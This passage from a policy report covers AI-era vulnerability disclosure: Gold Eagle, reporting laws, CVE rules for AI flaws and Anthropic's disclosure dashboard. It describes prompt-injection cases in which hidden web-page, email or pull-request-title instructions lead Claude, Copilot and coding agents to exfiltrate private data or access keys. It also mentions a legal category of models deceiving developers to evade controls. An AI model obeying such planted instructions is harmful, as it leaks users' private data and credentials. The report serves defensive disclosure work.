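There is little public evidence of results from Gold Eagle. At launch, the White House (2026) announced that it had begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. The Record reported that officials were still building a way to send flaws to defenders without leaks. Officials also didn't name the participating companies, though Anthropic had said it would join, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

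Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argues that Gold Eagle could make a flood of AI reports useful if it checked them before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she doubts it can do much to prevent duplicate scanning, because researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they like. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she adds that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each need to patch in a different order, so no central list can be right for all three.

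Staffing may be a more immediate problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts, which could leave reports waiting weeks or months. That wait would use up Anthropic's new 30-day window before anyone had contacted the maintainer. She also pointed out that the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA have built over decades.

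Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, sees no need for the scheme and would rather rebuild CISA. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects people to use it only for flaws that need national coordination, but thinks the government has an important role in telling operators what to do about a flaw. Corridor belongs to Athena, which Chainguard runs, so both men have an interest in private alternatives. That makes Lorenc's support for the government's advisory role more persuasive.

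That role could matter most to small operators. Bob Costello, a former CISA official, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information would help local governments that can't find and assess flaws themselves. They can't afford to join every private scheme, but they would still need staff to act on shared warnings.

Companies may hesitate to report a flaw to the government, especially before it has a fix. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some legal claims when they share information about threats and defences. Congress has renewed those protections for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want them to last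 until 2035. Even with the law in force, a company may need its lawyers to check whether the protections cover everything it shares through Gold Eagle.

### Legal duties to report

All of these schemes are voluntary. The law requires some reports, but a duty to report an incident isn't the same as a duty to report a flaw. A researcher who finds an email that makes an assistant forward private messages has found a flaw. It leads to an incident if a criminal uses that email to steal a customer's messages.

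| Law | What triggers a report | Time limit | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers use a flaw in a manufacturer's product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for more detail | The national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier AI model | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
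| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident involving a frontier AI model | 72 hours | New York State | 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, comes closest to a duty to report flaws. A manufacturer must report a flaw only after learning that an attacker has used it, so a researcher's private report of a flaw doesn't trigger the duty. The manufacturer must also report severe security incidents.

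Suppose the printer manufacturer learns at 9 am on 1 October 2026 that attackers are using a new flaw in its printers. It must send the first warning by 9 am on 2 October and further details by 9 am on 4 October. If it has a fix on 20 October, its final report is due within 14 days, by 3 November. It must also tell affected customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves. European authorities could therefore know about an unpatched flaw within a day. The team that first receives the warning normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries, but can delay this in exceptional cases if sharing it would create a security risk.

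SB 53's 15-day reporting limit applies to a narrow set of incidents. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model if either leads to injury or death. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an authority that can respond.

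Even a theft of private messages through the email assistant wouldn't meet that definition. Nor would the universal GPT-5.5 jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in April, because finding it harmed nobody. New York's shorter deadline will require companies to report serious incidents to the state sooner, but it won't create a general duty to report jailbreaks. Wiley's lawyers stress in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that filing a report with Gold Eagle doesn't replace an incident report.

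### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

None of these laws appears to have required the year's most important private disclosure. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies didn't disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when.

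Operators can't patch a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics as they would a software bug, so they have to replace the algorithm wherever they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A 30-day or 90-day disclosure window would end long before most organisations could make the same change.

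The first public warnings were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses endanger secrets that must be kept for years but don't let anyone read ordinary traffic today. Administrators who saw only one notice would have had very different ideas of the urgency, depending on which one they saw.

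With so few details, people online speculated that attackers had broken widely used encryption or would reach the banking system within days. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, traces part of the confusion to papers Anthropic had just published on a separate discovery in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum algorithms. Anyone who confused the two discoveries might have delayed adopting the standards that the government was recommending. The joint statement clarified that the papers were unrelated to the other discovery and that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected. By then, a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

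Defenders' options depended on how much they knew. Anthropic and OpenAI could replace the affected algorithms in their most critical systems first and add safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. US officials could do the same for government systems if the companies gave them the algorithms and methods, though the statement doesn't specify how much they received.

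A large bank or cloud company knew only that some current cryptography was weak. It could list where it uses older algorithms, bring its migration forward, and start with data that has to stay secret for many years. But it couldn't tell which of two older algorithms to replace first, so it could work for months on replacing a sound one before the weak one. A small business usually gets its cryptography inside other companies' products, so it could only install updates and ask suppliers for their migration dates. Cryptographers outside the group couldn't check the findings or help look for a temporary defence.

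The case for withholding the methods is strong, since attackers could use them long before most systems had changed. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is less clear. Naming them would help operators choose what to replace, but would also show other researchers, including hostile ones, where to look. The GPT-4 experiment in the previous section suggests that even a short description can make a flaw much easier to exploit, so keeping the names secret while critical systems migrate seems reasonable. But the companies set no date for releasing the names, so other operators can't plan for it.

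It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies separately found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory with a similar model could soon find it too, and the secret might not last long. If they found different ones, the case is weaker evidence about rediscovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't estimate how quickly rediscovery happens. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research.

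### When a head start is worth the risk

The best argument for telling some organisations early is that they can protect many other people. Cloudflare and Akamai, both Athena members, filter traffic for many websites and can sometimes block an attack before the sites' owners install a patch. A bank that gets the same warning mainly protects itself and its customers.

Each additional recipient might also leak the flaw. Suppose 14 organisations, the number of Athena members that Saini names, learn of it 30 days before the public fix, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is then 13%. With 100 recipients it would be 63%.

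The risk of a leak matters less when attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. At the lower rediscovery rate from the previous section (r = 0.1), outsiders have about a 10% chance of finding it within 30 days. The risk of a leak from the 14 recipients raises outsiders' chance of learning of it to 21%. Early warning then reduces the expected number of exposed users only if the recipients can protect at least 56% of all users. At r = 0.5, the chance rises from 39% to 47%, and the recipients need to protect only 17%. This calculation assumes that the recipients act immediately and that every outsider who learns of the flaw is an attacker.

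A flaw in PHP is a good candidate for early warning because a few hosting and security companies can protect a large share of websites. A flaw in the image library is a weaker candidate because the library is used in many products that no small group controls. Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for telling companies that can protect others much more than the case for telling a company that can protect only itself.

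Storing many undisclosed flaws together is riskier than sharing one privately. Moussouris calls such a collection a "bug jackpot" because a thief who broke into one database could get flaws in hundreds of projects. Government involvement doesn't remove that danger. She notes that CISA access keys sat in a public GitHub repository for six months. A clearing house could limit the damage from a breach by deleting technical details once a fix is out and keeping unpatched flaws in separate systems.

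Early access is also unfair when it depends on payment. Volunteers write much of the open-source code that everyone uses, yet paying companies may get repaired versions of it first. Saini accepts that immediate publication can help attackers, but wants vendors to report how long members have a fix before it reaches the public code and what share of findings ever leads to a public fix. He found that no vendor published either figure. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* similarly argues that AI companies could release combined, anonymous data on the flaws they find without breaking the ninety-day window. Chainguard could publish the median delay between its private and public fixes without identifying any flaw. A delay of a few days would do most users little harm, but a delay of several months would leave them exposed while members were protected.

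## When a fix leaves no public record

Some fixes never become public. Suppose the company behind the email assistant adds a filter overnight that stops the attack. Users install nothing and notice no change, and the company may never mention it. A business that used the assistant for its customers' email would want to know that strangers could have read those messages before the fix, because it might need to check its logs and warn people.

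The public record of a flaw in ordinary software usually starts with a CVE number. Whether an AI flaw gets one depends heavily on the company's policy and only partly on how much damage the flaw could do.

### Who can assign a number

Under the CVE Program rules in force since 25 August 2026, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign a CVE number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is in its scope, and someone has published the flaw or is expected to. It should also publish a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires other people to act or assess their own risk. The rules use "should" for recommendations, so a CNA can decline to do either without breaking them.

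A company that is the CNA for its own products decides first. If it refuses, the finder's options depend on whether the flaw is public:

- If the flaw is public and the company refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has 72 hours to get another CNA to assign a number.
- If the flaw is private and the company accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't number it, the request can go to a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE.
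- If the flaw is private and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the programme's dispute process.

In theory, a finder who has published can get a number within about six days even if the company refuses to assign one. A finder bound by a bounty's secrecy terms can't use that route. The August rules partly address this by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request a number without terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first. A company whose only channel was a bounty that forbade publication without its permission would probably fail this requirement.

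Each record also needs at least one public page about the flaw, separate from the record. If the company publishes no advisory, the finder or someone else has to write that page.

### Hosted services

For a time, only the provider of a hosted service could assign or request a CVE number for it. The current rules drop that restriction and forbid CNAs from refusing a number solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. When every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" so that readers can see they have no copy to update.

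Companies still differ widely on which flaws get CVE numbers. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. It also limits them to important, exploitable flaws found outside its normal internal security process. Google Cloud assigns them to critical flaws even when customers don't need to take any action, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Microsoft adopted a similar policy for its cloud services in 2024.

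OpenAI's policy probably doesn't break the rules, but it comes close. OpenAI could argue that it declines these numbers because users have nothing to install, not because the product is a cloud service. That argument works for a flaw that nobody could have used to reach customer data. It is weaker for the email assistant, because the business that used it still has a risk to assess after the fix.

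Willison (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Claude. Researchers built a website that told Claude it could find a user's profile only by following links one letter at a time. Each link Claude opened gave the site another letter, and the researchers recovered the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these instructions only to Claude, so a person who visited it would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping Claude's web tool from following links on the pages it fetched. It paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw itself. Users got the fix automatically, but they couldn't tell from it whether a website had already used the trick on them.

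There is a reasonable case against assigning a CVE number to every server-side fix. A large service may change its filters many times a week, and security teams already have more CVE records than they can read. Most of the new records would require no action from them. A narrower rule would meet most of the need by requiring a record only when an outsider could have reached customers' data or acted in their name. The record would give the dates between which this was possible. Anyone who didn't need these records could use the tag to filter them out.

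### Whether a model can have a CVE

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks rather than models. It sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three groups. Some describe bugs in the software around the model, such as insecure handling of user sessions, so the number belongs to that software. Others concern tampered model files or poisoned training data, which NVIDIA would track with supply-chain security tools. The rest describe statistical properties of models, such as memorised data or bias, which NVIDIA doesn't regard as vulnerabilities under the CVE definition.

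The argument against using CVE records is strongest for bias and false answers, where there would be no fixed version to recommend. It is weaker for tampered files, because the CVE rules let a CNA treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, and a downloaded model is a product with a name, a publisher and often a version. A CVE record could identify the file that a company running a poisoned model needs to delete.

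Prompt injection falls between these groups. Members of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, have discussed a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers, and prompt injection is one of its main subjects. Much like NVIDIA, the working group behind it emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models. On that view, the email assistant can have a CVE number while the model inside it does not. The company that built the assistant would then have to publish the record, even if only the model's developer can reduce the attack's success rate.

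The rules also allow a CNA to refuse to assign a number. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. A filter that catches most prompt injections could be considered inherently imperfect. The 2019 bypass of Cylance's malware detector would face the same objection today. Here too, it helps to begin the report with the stolen messages. If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, under the rules it should err on the side of assigning a number.

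OpenAI's numbering policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour altogether.

### EchoLeak and a $100 bounty

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that they could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it read the email along with internal files, followed the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image, without the employee having to click anything.

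Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It still published the flaw in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 ("critical"). Anyone who used Copilot could look up the CVE number, find the researchers' account and decide whether to examine old emails.

Another set of flaws had the opposite outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Aonan Guan, a security engineer, attacked three AI agents that work on code stored on GitHub. One was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security problems. Guan put commands in the title of a proposed change. Claude ran them and included the output in its findings, which the tool posted as a public comment. The output could contain the project's access keys for Anthropic's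 models and GitHub.

Similar attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. For Copilot, Guan hid the instructions in text that people reading the page don't see, and a developer then had to assign the task to the agent.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Rated it critical and blocked one command | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | Called it a known architectural limitation |
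| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| CVE number or advisory | None | None | None |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports the bounties and the companies' responses. Guan reported the first flaw in October 2025. Anthropic confirmed that the attack could steal GitHub keys, raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid a bounty in November. GitHub at first said it couldn't reproduce the Copilot attack, but paid a bounty in March 2026. The public heard about the attacks from Guan.

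Anthropic added a warning to the tool's documentation. ThreatCluster, a site that reposted Guan's account, quotes Anthropic's reply that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". A new user who reads the instructions in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* will see much the same warning. But a team that installed the tool a month before Anthropic added the warning would have had no reason to read the instructions again.

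The setup example in those instructions tells GitHub to run the newest version of the tool each time, so projects that copied it received Anthropic's change automatically. Projects that had locked their setup to one reviewed version, a common precaution against malicious updates, did not get it. The missing advisory therefore did the most harm to some of the more careful users. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle against the updated tool with different commands, though he hadn't tried a full bypass.

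EchoLeak received a CVE number even though Copilot's users had nothing to install. Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool received none, although it affected code that people ran in their own projects and that some of them needed to update. If hosting alone determined which flaws receive numbers, the opposite would have happened. OpenAI's policy might well have led to that result, with a number for a critical flaw in distributed software but none for a server-side flaw like EchoLeak.

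Because Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4, it would be less convincing for the company to defend its decision by saying that the tool was never meant to read text from strangers. Under the current rules, other CNAs should accept a supplier's own finding that its product has a vulnerability, so the rating would have been good evidence for anyone who requested a CVE number after Guan published. Anthropic itself didn't become a CNA until July 2026, according to Callahan (2026) in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. Another of its tools, which connects AI agents to code repositories, has three CVE numbers, according to The Next Web, so the company doesn't avoid them in general.

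### AI flaws among 128,000 CVE records

CVE records can at least show which AI flaws did get numbers. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used several language-model agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. The agents worked in an "actor-critic" design, in which one proposes an answer and another checks it. The system then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's list of attack types.

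| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in software used to build or run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks on the AI system itself | 0.52% | 670 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records describe traditional flaws. This may be because bugs in frameworks get identifiers easily and attacks on model behaviour don't. A simpler explanation is that researchers have looked for framework bugs longer, and the data can't distinguish between the two. More adversarial cases began to appear in 2024.

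The adversarial count is also sensitive to a low error rate in the classifier. If the classifier wrongly labelled 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would create about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the study found in total. The second agent should catch some errors, but a barometer built on this method would need people to check a sample of the positive cases every year.

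Many records don't contain enough detail for a person or a model to classify them. The description of EchoLeak is a single sentence about "AI command injection" that could disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention an email, hidden instructions or an image. Maugeri found that some of NIST's attack types hardly appeared in the records, and recommends adding the full advisory and related weakness entries to the analysis. Adding advisories would help with EchoLeak, but not with Guan's three attacks, which had no vendor advisories.

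The weakness codes that CNAs attach to records don't fully solve the problem. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses, has an entry for software that fails to separate untrusted input from a model's instructions. According to its guidance, jailbreaks and prompt injection through outside documents may need a different code. Two CNAs could reasonably file the same email attack under different codes, and a search for one code would miss records filed under the other.

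The number of records also doesn't equal the number of attack methods. Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share one CVE ID, while products with separate code should get separate IDs. Guan's one idea would have produced three records, and a hundred rewordings of the attack on one product would probably have produced one.

### Databases of AI flaws and incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI problems that the CVE system doesn't cover. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database are public collections, and MITRE runs an incident-sharing scheme as part of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and colleagues compared these organisations' reporting forms while designing FLARE-AI.

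| | AVID | AI Incident Database | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Mostly harm that someone has already reported publicly | Incidents |
| Anonymous reports | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory fields | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| All fields | 13–19 | 19 | 53 |
| Public reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordinates with other organisations | No | No | Yes |

All three accept reports about any company's system, so a finder doesn't need the company to agree that the problem is a vulnerability. This makes them useful for cases that CNAs reject. It also means the company has no obligation to check an entry or update it after a fix. Someone reading about a two-year-old flaw may have to test the current model to find out whether the flaw is still there.

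The same attack could enter each database at a different stage. Guan could submit the flaw to AVID before anyone had used it. If a thief then used it to steal a company's keys and a newspaper reported the theft, the case would suit the AI Incident Database. The company might prefer ATLAS, which could share the attack with other organisations without publicly naming the company. One flaw would then have three entries, possibly with no shared identifier, and anyone counting entries across the databases would have to read them to find the duplicates.

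None of these databases replaces a CVE number for a security team. Scanning software compares the products and versions on a company's computers with CVE records, so a team that relies on it won't see an AVID entry unless someone looks for it. The databases are better suited to researchers studying kinds of failure and to buyers checking a supplier's history before signing a contract.

### Less detail in the NVD

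Even an AI flaw with a CVE number may now have a sparse public record, because NIST (2026) prioritises analysing flaws that have been exploited or that affect federal systems or critical software. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still couldn't keep up with submissions.

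An AI coding agent from a small company might meet none of these criteria until someone attacked it. Until then, scanners could miss its record unless the CNA had supplied the product details itself.

NIST has also stopped re-analysing every record that changes after its first analysis. It now re-analyses a record only if it knows that a change materially affects the information NIST added. This may affect records of AI flaws more than those of ordinary bugs, because a company often deploys a partial fix, learns that a reworded attack still works and changes the product again. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, a new score or another look at a changed record, which helps a security team that already knows which record it needs.

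In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute. They argued that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. Treating the NVD as part of a wider problem makes sense because a faster database would still have no entry for a flaw that was never given a CVE number.

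### The CVE Program's forum and pilot

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, held on 30 July 2026. The CVE Program (2026) organised it mainly to hear about the many flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, and flaws in AI products came up much less often. Some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports. Several said that obvious junk was giving way to long, professional-looking reports that were still wrong and were harder to deal with.

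Daniel Larson of CISA explained that numbering slows down when AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects or in libraries buried inside other products, because it may be unclear which CNA is responsible. A CNA of last resort then has to decide with incomplete technical information, while the suppliers who could confirm the flaw are overloaded. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said inconsistent product names make it hard to connect a flaw in a library to the products that contain it, so customers get false alarms that staff have to sort out by hand.

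Participants also mentioned using AI to draft records, reproduce flaws and add missing details. But Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research in which language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at assigning it the exact weakness code. They often chose the right family of weaknesses but the wrong one within it. If this is right, automatically completed records could make the gaps in the NVD less visible without making the data more accurate, and the same problem could affect Maugeri's sorting of AI attacks into NIST's types.

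The forum ended without clear agreement on wider changes to the programme. The organisers planned a larger survey and asked working groups to identify specific projects. They were right to treat the live poll as a trial, because 44% of participants assigned or published CVE records for work. Volunteer maintainers and ordinary users of AI products would probably have chosen different priorities.

The programme has a more concrete plan for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which these companies could assign CVE numbers to their own discoveries. A participant must provide reproducible evidence for each finding, propose a fix where feasible, and have a person validate the finding. It may not number a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. It must offer other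 suppliers the choice of a different CNA, and can assign the number itself if none has done so after 72 hours.

Under the trial, the image library could have had an identifier by 7 March, three days after the private report. The maintainer of rclone, by contrast, was waiting weeks. The trial could remove one delay from the new 30-day disclosure windows. It could also add many records, since by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and listed 733 identifiers.

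But the pilot applies to flaws that AI companies find in other suppliers' products. It gives outsiders no faster way to get CVE numbers for flaws in the AI companies' own services. OpenAI could take part and still decline to assign a number to a flaw on its servers, as long as it followed the ordinary rules. A simple extra condition would require participants to publish each year how many valid outside reports they fixed on their own servers and how many of those received a public record. These counts would give outsiders a first estimate of how much the CVE list leaves out, without revealing any attack.

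## A tracker run by the finder: Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

A finder can count flaws long before they have CVE numbers. Anthropic has done this since 22 May 2026 on a dashboard of flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software.

The dashboard covers only part of what those models find. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that it excludes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, according to Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026). The dashboard therefore can't show whether Project Glasswing as a whole has succeeded.

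### From candidates to patches

These are the counts from the update of 2 November 2026, with Anthropic's definitions in plainer words.

| Stage | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before any human check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that an outside security firm has checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged to be real | 6,009 |
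| Reported | Findings sent to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that a maintainer has responded to | 3,635 |
| Patched | Reported findings that maintainers have since fixed | 629 |
| Identifiers | CVE records (230) and GitHub advisories (503) | 733 |

Anthropic calls the 5,087 findings "disclosed", but it means that it has told the maintainers. Most of these flaws are still secret.

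Findings reach maintainers by two routes. Six outside firms reproduce candidates, judge whether they are real and how severe, and write reports on the confirmed ones. This route had produced 1,862 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) straight to maintainers without that check, and it warns that they may contain false positives. In May, Anthropic said it sent all its direct reports at the maintainers' request. By November, it listed such requests as only one of the reasons for sending reports directly, so some maintainers may now be getting unchecked reports they didn't ask for.

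The main ratios have all risen since the first snapshot.

| Ratio | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, out of those reviewed | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported, out of all candidates | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| Patched, out of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The 94.2% describes only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high-severity, so the reviewed group isn't a random sample, and the rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different. The firms also count a real bug as a "true positive" even if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear.

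Part of the rise to 94.2% must come from changes to older results. On 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November the reviewed total had grown by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433, and new reviews can't account for the extra 65 confirmations. Either someone reclassified at least 65 older findings as real, or Anthropic removed at least 65 rejected ones from the reviewed total. Either could be a legitimate correction, but Anthropic includes neither in its list of changes between updates.

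The 13.4% mostly reflects how slowly people can check what the models produce. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The queue is still growing. Between May and November, Claude added 14,947 candidates while the number of reports rose by 3,491, a ratio of more than four to one.

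The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than they had reported. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. A disclosure window starts only when the maintainer gets a report, so none of Anthropic's deadlines apply to these bugs yet. If a bug waits six months to be reported, shortening the window from 90 days to 30 would not reduce that wait.

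The 12.4% partly reflects how little time many maintainers have had, because Anthropic has sent more than two-thirds of its reports since May. Suppose a finder sends 100 reports a month and maintainers fix each one in exactly three months. After four months, the finder will have sent 400 reports and maintainers will have fixed 100, or 25%, even though they will eventually fix them all.

That is only part of the explanation. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those 1,596 reports after more than five months. Anthropic has since struck out some reports as duplicates, which makes the true share somewhat higher, but many of the early reports have clearly gone unfixed. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI scanning project, reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, and he credits the checks his team makes before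 contacting anyone. He has his own service to promote, and 120 findings in 15 projects are far easier to handle than thousands, but the comparison suggests that careful checking helps get flaws fixed.

An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer has responded, possibly to reject the report. Anthropic's main page defines a patched flaw as one with a released fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which could mean that the fix is in the project's code but not yet in a version users can install. A patch that lands after a report may also be unrelated to it.

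The 733 identifiers don't match flaws one to one. Three GitHub advisories for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, each list the same three findings, and one of those findings also has two CVE numbers. The measure has also changed since May, when Anthropic reported that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had an identifier. It now counts the identifiers themselves, including those for flaws without a patch. Plotting 88 and 733 on the same graph would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth.

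### How the ledger works

Below the totals, Anthropic publishes a ledger with 7,349 entries, one for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash commitment, a fingerprint of a secret document that readers can use to check the document once it is released. The ledger lets Anthropic put a finding on record without telling attackers what it is.

Anthropic makes the fingerprint with SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns a text of any length into 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different fingerprint. There is no publicly known practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint or to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

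Suppose Claude had found the overflow in the image library. Anthropic would put the details into a document with a fixed set of fields, including the project, the exact version of the code, the type of bug, its location, the severity ratings, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. The document would contain the damaged image's own fingerprint instead of the image, so Anthropic could publish the document without handing out a working attack. The fields have to be in a set order with no extra spaces, because files with the same content but different spacing would produce different fingerprints.

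Readers learn about the flaw in stages.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
| After the report | Also the status, the discovery date and any severity ratings |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug |
| If Anthropic withdraws the finding before publishing it | Only the hash and date, struck through |

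On 2 November the newest entry consisted of the date 1 November 2026, a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b and the label "pre-disclosure". When the window for that flaw closes, its entry should link to a page with the original document. A reader can then download the document, run it through any SHA-3-512 program and compare the result with the hash in the ledger, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

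This check is much stronger if the reader uses an old copy of the ledger that someone else saved. A match with an archived copy from November would prove that the text existed then, while a match with today's page shows only that the document and the page agree, and Anthropic controls both. Anthropic also publishes a checksum for each snapshot of the whole dashboard, so anyone who kept the old checksum could detect a later change to that snapshot's data.

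A commitment can't prove that the flaw is real, because someone can hash a mistaken report as easily as a correct one. It also can't prove an earlier discovery date. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date may be earlier than the day the hash was calculated or published. If another researcher claimed to have found the same flaw first, only a saved copy of the ledger would help settle the dispute.

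Readers also can't use the ledger to confirm that the list is complete, and it almost certainly isn't. In November it had 193 entries awaiting a report, far fewer than the 4,147 confirmed findings that the firms had not reported. Even if every duplicate and withdrawn entry came from that group, nearly 1,900 confirmed findings would still be unaccounted for. Anthropic may have sent some of them directly, but it has probably published no hash for many of the others.

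Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, which makes mistakes harder to hide. If it posted hashes for 100 findings and published only the 60 that turned out well, readers would still see the hashes of the other 40. But they often couldn't tell what went wrong. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was mistaken, if the problem was already known, or if someone edited the document, which changes its hash. The 419 withdrawn entries are therefore not all false alarms.

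### VulnCheck's three audits

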